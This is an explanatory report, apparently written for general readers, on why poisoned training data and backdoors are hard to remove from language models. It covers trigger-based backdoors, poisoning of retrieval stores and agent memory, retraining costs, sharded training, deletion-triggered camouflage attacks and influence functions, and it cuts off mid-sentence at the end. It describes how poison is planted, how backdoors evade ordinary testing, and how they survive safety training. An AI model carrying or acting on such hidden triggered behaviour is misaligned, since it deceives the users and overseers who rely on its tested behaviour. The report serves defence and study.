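# Why poisoned training data is hard to remove from a language model's weights

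## What poisoned training data is, and what it would mean to remove it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places text in the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to it because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. This report is about what a developer can do after a model has learned from poisoned text.

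What it means to remove poisoned text depends on where the text ended up. Many systems search a collection of documents while they answer, and a bad document in that collection stops having an effect once someone deletes it. Training on a text instead changes the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs. There is no equivalent way to delete a text from the weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn policymakers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* against picturing a model as a database with entries that can be deleted, because nobody can point to the part of the weights that holds a given training example.

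### How training turns text into weights

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training starts from random weights. The training program draws a batch of text and measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. This measure is the loss. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the resulting list of rates, one per weight, is the gradient. Finally it moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and draws the next batch. In symbols:

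wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, Bₜ)

Here wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

Training adjusts a model's weights in many steps, one for each batch of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of openly published models, had gone through 71,000 batches halfway through its training. Pages on unrelated subjects, such as birds and tax law, adjust the same weights, and each adjustment is added to the earlier ones.

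The final weights equal the random starting weights minus a sum of gradient terms, one for each batch. Training programs do not normally keep these terms, so a developer who wanted to try undoing a bad document by adding its term back would usually have no record of it. Each term is as large as the model, so a full record of the first half of that Pythia run would hold about 490 trillion numbers.

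Keeping the gradients would not be enough. Suppose the bad document arrived in batch 1,000. The program calculated the gradient for every later batch at weights that the document had already shifted. Adding back the gradient term for batch 1,000 leaves these indirect effects in place and produces weights that no training run would have reached. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the dependence of each update on all earlier updates as one of the reasons why removing data from a trained model is hard.

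Training also involves randomness. Training programs draw batches in random order and often run many processes in parallel without fixing which finishes first, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights. If a developer trains one model with the document and another without it, the difference between their weights isn't a clean measure of the document's contribution, because some of it is due to chance.

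### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first, uses very large amounts of text, and costs the most. Fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and adapts the existing model to a purpose, such as answering questions politely. Attackers can poison the data at either stage. Some aim to make the model worse at everything, and others to make it produce a wrong result on a few chosen inputs.

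This report is mostly about the backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In a harmless example, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model with some poisoned text mixed in. The model learned to switch from English to German whenever a certain phrase appeared, and otherwise continued in English.

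Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour, in this case switching to German. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model stays in English. Right after poisoning, the attack success rate was close to 100 percent, and the other two scores had not fallen.

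This makes the hidden behaviour hard for a defender to detect. A developer who tests such a model on ordinary questions sees ordinary answers, and even an input close to the trigger reveals nothing. The German example is easy to picture and harmless, but in a real attack the hidden behaviour might be complying with requests that the model normally refuses.

### Where deletion works: documents outside the model

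By contrast, in retrieval-augmented generation, a language model consults a store of documents when it answers a question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes three components of this design, which are the store, a retriever and the language model. The retriever turns the question and each stored passage into separate lists of numbers, compares them, and picks the few passages most similar to the question. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes its answer from them.

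Such a store is easy to poison. Zou and colleagues chose questions and a false answer for each, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and planted passages supporting the false answers. When they added five passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the target questions. This attack succeeds as often as many attacks on training data, but the repair is different.

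A planted passage works only if the retriever selects it and the model then follows it. The passage never changes the weights, so deleting it leaves the system as it would have been had nobody planted it. The operator doesn't have to retrain the model or guess what effects of the passage remain.

Separate objects also leave a trail. The operator can log which passages the retriever supplied for each answer, and work back from a bad answer to its cause. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics that does this:

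1. A user reports a wrong answer, along with the question that produced it.
2. The system retrieves the five passages closest to that question and asks a language model, for each one, whether it pushes towards the reported answer.
3. It removes the passages that do, lets the retriever fill the gaps, and examines the newcomers.
4. It stops when it has found five harmless passages for the question.

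Zhang and colleagues tested this against three attacks on three question-answering collections, with 50 wrong answers in each combination. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4 percent of the passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. The procedure also helps when there was no attack, because if the wrong answer persists after the clean-up, the operator can conclude that it came from the model itself.

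*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion more directly in a related kind of store, the written notes that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) often keep between sessions. The experimenters planted false notes, then deleted them and ran the same tasks again. Between 90.5 and 96.4 percent of the answers that had been wrong were now right, depending on the type of attack. The experimenters knew exactly which notes to delete because they had planted them.

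Real operators do not know this, and deletion still requires finding every bad passage. RAGForensics depends on users to notice and report wrong answers, and it cannot trace attacks that aim to cause random errors instead of one chosen answer. Attackers can also file false reports to get harmless documents removed, a weakness that *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) acknowledges in its own tracing method. Some of the attacks that Gao and colleagues studied spread the harmful content over several notes, each of which looks plausible alone. Even after the visible entry is deleted, summaries, search indexes and copies can preserve what it contained, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

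Poison can also be part of a useful document. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that tools that work on whole passages force operators to remove either too much or too little. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven clean-up procedures on an agent's memory containing 30 hostile entries of five kinds. The best procedure deleted entries that came from untrusted sources, which eliminated four of the kinds. The fifth kind was an instruction embedded in an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure removed it without also destroying the good content. As a fallback, the tool sets such notes aside for a person to read.

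The operator of a data store has to find the bad passage and its copies, which is sometimes very hard, but deleting them then completes the removal.

Some researchers have treated this as a reason to keep risky text out of the weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models only on text with permissive licences and put copyrighted material in a separate store that the model retrieves text from when it runs. They did this for legal reasons, but the advantages they list also apply to poisoned data: the operator can see which stored text contributed to an output and can remove a single example at any time. In their tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, the store closed 90 percent of the performance gap with a comparable model trained on a much broader collection. This suggests the design need not reduce performance much, at least for models of the size they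 used (1.3 billion weights), though it doesn't help with a model that has already trained on poisoned data.

### Three standards of removal

People can mean different things when they say they have removed something from a model. Suppose the developer of the model that switches to German has discovered the trigger and applied a repair.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour no longer appears in tests, where the developer enters prompts with the trigger phrase and the model answers in English. A filter that strips the phrase from every prompt before it reaches the model would achieve this, and so might some extra training on examples where the phrase is followed by English text. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without it gets German again. The extra training does change the weights, but perhaps only enough to hide the old behaviour. Suppression means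 that the planted behaviour stops appearing while the weights can still produce it.

Suppression is popular partly because true removal is difficult. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, explains that true removal often means modifying all of a model's weights, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model's other abilities. A good filter may also be all a company needs if it is only worried about what users see through its own website.

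A stronger claim is that the behaviour does not come back. To test this, the developer trains the repaired model a little further on text unrelated to the trigger, then tries the phrase again. If the model answers in German, the repair left part of the backdoor in place. The developer can also retrain the repaired model on a few examples of the backdoor and see how quickly it relearns the behaviour. Any model will learn to answer a phrase in German if someone trains it to, so the developer needs to compare the result with that of a model that never had the backdoor. Faster learning in the repaired model suggests that some of the backdoor remained. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, recommend recovery tests of this general kind, with a clean model for reference.

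The strictest standard is exact removal, which means obtaining a model equivalent to one trained without the poison. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce a range of models, some more probable than others. Yoon and colleagues therefore define exact removal in terms of probability distributions. A procedure achieves it if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained on the whole training set minus the forget set, the examples to be removed. A looser version, approximate removal, allows the two distributions to differ by up to a stated tolerance. The developer then has to say whether the difference is measured on the weights or on the outputs.

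A model may still sometimes show the poisoned behavior after exact removal. Suppose the trigger had been "auf Wiedersehen". A model that never saw any poison might well answer that phrase in German now and then, simply because the phrase is German, and a model with the poison exactly removed should do so equally often. A repaired model that never answers it in German would do better on a test of suppression but would fail the strict standard. Bogen and colleagues make the more general point that removing data from the training set does not guarantee that a model will never produce something resembling it.

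Bourtoule and colleagues thought that exact removal is more than a victim of poisoning needs, because the victim only needs the damage undone. They designed their definition for privacy law, where a person may demand that a model carry no trace of their data. Their view of poisoning seems right if the developer can be sure that the damage is undone. A developer who knew that the German habit was gone for good would have little reason to care whether the weights followed the right probability distribution.

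The first two standards are hard to verify because tests cover only the prompts and further training that somebody thought to try. Exact removal by retraining avoids this problem. If the poison was never in the training data, the weights cannot contain a trigger from it, including triggers the developer doesn't know about. Researchers therefore still use exact removal as the reference point, even when they would accept less.

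A backdoor is a learned behavior, not a memorized text. Yoon and colleagues use poisoning to illustrate why it is a mistake to judge forgetting by whether a model can still recite the deleted text. The German-switching model still switches languages even if it cannot reproduce a single poisoned document.

### The argument in four premises

The case that poison is hard to remove from weights can be set out in steps, which the following sections examine in turn.

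1. **Exact removal needs retraining and a list of the poison.** Someone has to train again without the bad documents, either from the beginning or from a copy of the weights saved before the first of them arrived, and has to know which documents to leave out. An incomplete list can spoil the result. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tampered with 1 percent of the training data of image classifiers in most of their main tests, and found that retraining without 80 percent of the tampered examples was not enough to undo the harm.

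2. **The list is hard to obtain.** Training keeps no log of which document changed which weight. The poison may also be tiny, since about 250 documents can suffice to plant a backdoor. And where RAGForensics starts from a user's report of a bad answer, a backdoor gives users nothing to report until somebody enters the trigger.

3. **Cheaper changes to the weights are unreliable.** Further training, cutting out parts of the network and the methods known as unlearning all try to avoid the cost of starting again. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples, and none of the eight could undo every type of attack they tried. Ordinary safety training, the fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, left the backdoors in place in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents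 study of 2024.

4. **Success is hard to check.** A tester who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. One who does know it can establish that the behaviour has stopped appearing, which is compatible with suppression. The proper comparison would be with a model trained without the poison, and a developer who had that model would not need the repair.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of exact removal. The other three are claims about current methods, and better methods could weaken any of them. They also affect one another. A reliable way of checking whether a repair worked would make repairs that cost less than retraining much more attractive, because a developer could try several and keep one that worked. Without such a check, a developer who learns that a model has been poisoned can either retrain it using a list of poisoned data that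 may be incomplete, or accept a repair whose failure might show only when someone types the trigger phrase.

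## Retraining without the poisoned data, and what it costs

The surest way to get poison out of a model is to discard the model and train a new one without the bad documents. The developer starts from fresh random weights and keeps every other setting the same. The new model reuses nothing from the old one, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. Bourtoule and colleagues treat retraining from scratch as a kind of certificate, because anyone who can confirm which data went into the new run knows that the deleted documents did not influence it.

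A developer can get this certificate only if they can afford a second training run and someone can list the documents to delete.

### The price of a second run

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and computing the gradient takes about four more. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the rule to estimate the computation needed to train a small model. It takes the rule from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text.

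Take a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text.

1. The run needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
2. A GPU, the type of chip that does this work, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One GPU would need 1.8 billion seconds, which is 500,000 hours.
3. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the run costs about 1 million dollars.

With 1,000 GPUs, the developer would wait about three weeks. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes the same speed and price in its budget, but both can vary a good deal. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's top speed and that a GPU-hour costs between 1.50 and 3 dollars. With those figures, the same run would cost about 0.9 to 4 million dollars.

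Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over three GPU-hours, and costs about $7. Pretraining uses 150,000 times as many tokens, so its cost is higher by the same factor.

The rule fits real runs reasonably well. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly published model with 32 billion weights. The model's first pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The rule and the assumed speed predict about 730,000 GPU-hours for that phase, while the developers' account of it adds up to about 980,000.

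Published cost figures for whole models vary widely. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a laboratory with little money pretrained a model of about 2 billion weights. *EngGPT2* (2026) breaks down the cost of a mid-sized European model. At the top end, the research institute Epoch AI has estimated the cost of xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

| Training run | What the figure covers | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
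| Worked example, 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 3.3 | $7 |
| *Puro-2B* | Pretraining | 22,500 | under $5,090 |
| EvoLM-4B, priced in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* | Pretraining on 320 billion tokens | 17,000 | $26,000 |
| *EngGPT2* | All stages | 250,000 | €500,000 |
| Worked example, 8 billion weights | Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | $1 million |
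| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion weights | All stages and evaluation | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Grok 4, estimated by Epoch AI | Whole training run | 246 million | $490 million |

The Grok 4 estimate is rough because it rests on vague public statements by xAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 700 times the worked example. The newest models have probably cost more, since Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

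Whether retraining is too expensive depends heavily on the model. A university group could retrain a model like Puro-2B fairly easily, but a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to retrain a poisoned frontier model.

A developer who retrains a model only has to repeat the final training run, because they already know what their earlier experiments showed. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs of released models made up only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

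Time may matter as much as money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Repeating that run would delay whatever the company planned to train next. Older models are easier to retrain, but by the time retraining a model is easy, its developer has usually replaced it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site of the time could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, more than 20 times a month.

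### The stages after pretraining

A new pretrained model also needs new post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. The developer can reuse the post-training data and code, but not the old weight changes, because those were calculated for the previous model.

Post-training used to add little to the total cost. It took about 4,000 of the 250,000 GPU-hours in *EngGPT2*, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Post-training's share has grown since late 2024, when developers found ways to improve a model's reasoning by spending far more on this stage. For Olmo 3, post-training took about nine of the 56 days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. The team then continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make an improved version.

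The developer must also repeat the evaluation, because the old test results don't carry over to the retrained model. Training involves chance, so the new model will differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the poison.

### Poison that arrived late

Retraining is much cheaper when the poison entered near the end of training.

Poison is easiest to remove when it is in the fine-tuning data. If the developer still has a clean copy of the model from before fine-tuning, they can return to it, remove the bad examples and fine-tune again. In the worked example this costs about 7 dollars, and the result meets the strictest standard of removal. Souly and colleagues found that a small and nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough for an attack in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining, so attacks at this stage are a real danger. Retraining this way fails if some of the poison was also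 in the pretraining data, because the "clean" copy then already contains a backdoor.

If the poison is in the pretraining data, the developer may be able to roll back to a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, along with whatever else the training program needs to resume. Developers routinely save checkpoints in case a machine fails. If one dates from before the model was trained on the first poisoned document, training can resume from there on the cleaned data. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that without a saved copy, the developer cannot recover the earlier weights.

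How much compute a rollback saves depends on when the first poisoned document appeared in training. If that was 90 percent of the way through, the developer repeats only the last tenth of the run. Many developers train on special collections of text after the main pretraining phase, and retraining to remove poison in one of those would take fairly little compute. In *EngGPT2*, everything after the main phase took about 18,000 GPU-hours, or 7 percent of the total.

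Rolling back saves little when many poisoned documents are scattered through the training data. If k poisoned documents sit at random positions in the training order, the first arrives, on average, after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run. Bourtoule and colleagues use the same formula to find how far back in training a batch of deletion requests will reach. With 250 documents, which can be enough for a backdoor, the fraction is 1/251, or 0.4 percent. In the worked example, the first poisoned document would arrive after about 60 billion of the 15 trillion tokens, and rolling back to just before it would save 2,000 of the 500,000 GPU-hours.

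People who only downloaded the finished weights can usually do neither of these things, because they have no training data to clean and no checkpoint to return to. Some developers, such as Pythia's, have published intermediate checkpoints, but a downloader would still have to pay for the rest of the run. If they have only added some fine-tuning, it may be more practical to repeat that fine-tuning on a different base model. Otherwise they depend on the original developer, or on repairs that work directly on the weights.

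### Splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) that reduces the computation needed to delete data later.

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models exchange no information, so an example can influence only the model for its own shard.
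2. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for an example to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the checkpoint before the slice that contained the example.

With 20 shards, deleting one example means retraining on a twentieth of the data. Slicing reduces that retraining by up to another third on average. The removal is still exact, because the developer has in effect retrained every part of the system that the example could have affected.

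The experiments compared SISA, using 20 shards of 50 slices each, with ordinary retraining. SISA handled eight deletions from a collection of shopping records 4.63 times as fast, and 18 deletions from a collection of house-number pictures 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs with 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy with five guesses allowed per picture fell by 19 percentage points. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting from a model already trained on other pictures.

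These savings depend on deleting only a few examples. Bourtoule and colleagues had privacy requests in mind, which they expected to involve around one example in a million. Poison is also a tiny share of the data, but what matters for SISA is how many shards it reaches. If K bad documents fall at random into S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

The term (1 − 1/S)ᴷ is the probability that a given shard receives none of the documents. With 20 shards, ten bad documents reach about eight shards and 60 reach about 19. With 250, the formula gives 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁵⁰), or 19.9999, and the chance that even one shard receives none is about 1 in 18,000. The developer therefore has to retrain everything, just as they would without shards. Slicing doesn't help either, because each shard contains about a dozen bad documents and one of them is likely to be in an early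 slice.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings from sharding last only while the number of deletions is less than about three times the number of shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists as one of SISA's weaknesses deletion requests that affect several shards at once.

Using more shards would reduce the retraining but make the models worse. With 1,000 shards, 250 scattered documents would reach about 221 shards, so the developer would repeat 22 percent of the training. But each 8-billion-weight model would learn from only 15 billion tokens, or about two per weight, compared with about 20 per weight for the models Souly and colleagues trained. The system would also have to run 1,000 models to produce each answer. Even on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy drop by more than five percentage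 points with more than 20 shards.

A developer who can guess where deletion requests will come from can reduce retraining by grouping that data in the same shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this for groups of users who are especially likely to ask for deletion. Similarly, a developer could keep all the text from one website in a single shard, or group the least trusted sources together. Removing poison that came from one source would then take little retraining, though this wouldn't hold for poison from many sources.

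Sharding might do more to prevent a backdoor than to remove one. Each of the 20 models would see only 12 or 13 of the 250 documents. Since the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data, 12 or 13 may be too few to plant the backdoor in any of the models.

### Retraining from an incomplete list

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly which documents to delete. This is realistic in the privacy cases SISA was meant for, because people ask for their own data to be removed. Attackers don't disclose which documents they poisoned. A developer may learn about an attack from a tip-off or from checking a sample of the data, and Goel and colleagues argue that either is likely to reveal only part of the poison.

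Researchers tested what happens when a developer retrains with only a partial list of the poisoned data. In one test, they took 50,000 small photographs, put a patch of white pixels in the corner of 500, and labelled all 500 as the same category, whatever they showed. The trained model then put any picture with the patch into that category. To simulate a developer who knew about only some of the altered photographs, they retrained from scratch with 10 percent of them removed, then 20 percent, and so on.

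Retraining had no effect on the backdoor unless the developer had identified at least 80 percent of the altered pictures. About 100 of the 500 were enough to teach the new model the same backdoor. A developer who had identified too few would pay for the whole run and still have a backdoored model.

An incomplete list of the bad data can still help against another kind of tampering. The researchers swapped the labels on half the pictures in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs, so that the model confused them. Each additional bad label that the developer found and removed made the retrained model somewhat better. A backdoor is harder to remove with an incomplete list because the model can learn its simple pattern from a few examples.

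These were image classifiers, and the 80 percent figure probably doesn't carry over to language models. But the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem. If about 250 documents are enough whatever the size of the training set, a developer who finds and removes 750 out of 1,000 poisoned documents may still end up with a backdoored model, because 250 remain.

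Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, did better than retraining. It is a form of approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights instead of training new ones. It finds weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. With only 10 percent of the altered pictures identified, it removed the white-patch backdoor. The researchers argue that the backdoor depended on a small number of weights, so a few examples were enough to find them. The method had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs, which was spread over many weights. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points in one collection and three in another.

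Retraining is not always the best option when the list of poisoned documents is incomplete. It removes the influence of the listed documents, but the model still learns from any poisoned documents missing from the list. A method that uses the known examples to find the backdoor could, in principle, also remove the effect of the undiscovered ones. The developer could instead use the known examples to search for the rest, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when there are few known examples and the tampering is hard to see.

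### When deleting data activates the attack

Deleting part of an attacker's data can also activate the attack. In *Hidden Poison* (2023), Di, Douglas and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker plants two sets of pictures. The first teaches the model to misclassify one target image, and the second, which they call camouflage, cancels that effect. A model trained on both sets behaves normally and classifies the target image correctly. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, for example through a privacy request. When the developer retrains without it, the new model misclassifies the target image.

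They give the example of a social media company that uses a model to filter images. An attacker could prepare the model to pass a damaging picture of a politician as safe, and then send the deletion request just before an election.

In the main experiments, the developer retrained from scratch. The camouflage hid a working attack at least 70 percent of the time for four of the six neural networks that Di and colleagues tested on a standard collection of small photographs, and about 30 percent of the time for the other two. Overall accuracy hardly changed at any stage, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing. The attack also worked when the developer used an approximate unlearning method, Amnesiac Unlearning, instead of retraining.

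The attacker needs detailed knowledge of how the model works, and Di and colleagues tested the attack only on image classifiers, targeting a single chosen image. They did not establish whether a backdoor could be camouflaged in the same way, and they note that later work found defences against the poisoning method they used.

A developer investigating an attack could make the same mistake without any request from the attacker, by finding the camouflage first and deleting it. By the strict definition, the retraining in these experiments succeeded because it produced exactly the kind of model that the remaining data would produce, even though that data still contained the poison.

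## How influence functions trace behaviour to training examples, and how accurate they are

A developer has to find the poisoned documents before retraining without them. Data attribution methods could help by estimating, after training, how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. If the estimates are good, the developer could read the highest-scoring documents first instead of searching through billions. Much of the research uses influence functions, which are formulas for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining the model.

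### Leaving one example out

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, train the model again with everything else unchanged, and see what happens to the behaviour. To put a number on the behaviour, researchers choose a query, which is a prompt together with a particular answer, and measure the model's loss on that answer. A higher loss means that the model considers the answer less likely. The leave-one-out influence of a training example z on a query q is

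L(q, w₋z) − L(q, w)

Here L is the loss, w is the weights after training on every example, and w₋z is the weights after training on every example except z. If the result is positive, removing z made the answer less likely, so z had supported it.

For a backdoor, the query would be a prompt containing the trigger, paired with the planted response. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write that query.

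Measuring this for every example would take one training run per example. The model in the earlier worked example (8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens) would need 15 billion runs if its documents average 1,000 tokens each, and each run would cost about 1 million dollars. One run per document would still be too few, because chance differences between runs can easily hide the effect of a single document. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) that the number of runs per example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

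### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions date from 1970s robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The derivation starts from weights w that minimise the average loss over n training examples.

1. Give the example z a little extra weight, ε, in that average. The best weights shift slightly, to w(ε). Setting ε to −1/n would remove the example completely.
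2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. So for every ε, the average gradient over the training set plus ε times the gradient for z must equal zero.
3. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H · dw/dε + ∇L(z, w) = 0, where ∇L(z, w) is the gradient for z and H is a matrix called the Hessian. Rearranging gives dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w), which says how the weights respond to the extra weight on z.
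4. Multiply by the gradient for the query to find how the query's loss responds.
5. Multiply by −1/n to get from a little extra weight to removal.

The outcome is the influence function's estimate of the leave-one-out influence:

L(q, w₋z) − L(q, w) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

The rightmost term, the training example's gradient, describes how z pushes on the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting change in the weights. The query gradient then measures how much that change affects the model's output on the query.

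The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss. It has one entry for every pair of weights, which gives the rate at which the gradient entry for one weight changes as the other weight moves. Dropping one training example hardly moves the weights in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, but it can move them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

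Suppose a model has a single weight, the training examples are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the loss for each example is half the squared distance between the weight and the number. The best weight is the average, 5. The gradient for the example 8 is 5 − 8 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 8 will move the weight by −3/4, to 4.25. The weight actually moves to 4, the average of the remaining numbers. The estimate is off because a quarter of the data is a large amount to remove. If one number were removed from 1,000, the predicted movement would be off by only 0.1 percent.

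The formula works well for simple models. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression classifier, whose loss has a single minimum, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The changes it predicted closely matched those measured after retraining.

A language model's Hessian is far too big to use directly. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 8 billion squared, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹, entries, which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting this one would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, some 700,000 times as many as the training run.

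### Making the calculation affordable

Influence functions require only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. Koh and Liang approximated this product with iterative methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that one of these methods, LiSSA, often takes thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

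Scoring the training examples also takes a lot of computation, because the formula needs a gradient for each one. Computing gradients for the whole training set takes about as much arithmetic as training did, so a developer who scores every pretraining document has done roughly as much computation as retraining would take before deleting anything. Researchers often score only a sample of the documents to reduce the computation, but a developer who did this could miss most of the poison.

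Gradient similarity takes the least compute of these methods because it leaves out the Hessian. It compares the direction in which a training example pushes the weights with the direction in which the query would push them. Without the Hessian's correction for curvature, directions that affect the model broadly can dominate the scores.

TracIn estimates influence from the whole training run, not just the final model. Each training step on z changed the query's loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the loss gradients for z and the query at that step, and TracIn adds up these changes. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it doesn't use a Hessian. But developers can calculate these changes only at the checkpoints they saved, and the sum leaves out how each step on z altered later steps.

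Another group of methods compresses the gradients, because billions of them would take too much storage at full size. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to a shorter list of numbers while approximately preserving how similar any two gradients are. The developer can compute these lists once and reuse them for every query. TRAK also averages over several checkpoints, so its accuracy depends partly on how many the developer has the resources to use. TrackStar compresses the gradients too, and replaces the Hessian with a table of how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that this table only loosely approximates the true curvature.

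K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the Hessian. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, a simplified Hessian that treats the network's outputs as changing linearly with the weights. It then ignores interactions between layers and assumes that each layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a block of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries with two matrices of 16.8 million entries each. EK-FAC makes one more pass over the data to correct some of the error from the independence assumption. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time.

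### What the derivation assumes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. Their derivation relies on assumptions that hold for logistic regression but not for language models.

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, to save computation or to avoid fitting the training data too closely. If they then continue training without the example z, much of the change in the weights comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with z. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The part due to this extra training was the largest for a small language model. A neural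 network also has many minima. The formula describes small movements around the present weights, while retraining from new random weights can end at quite different ones.

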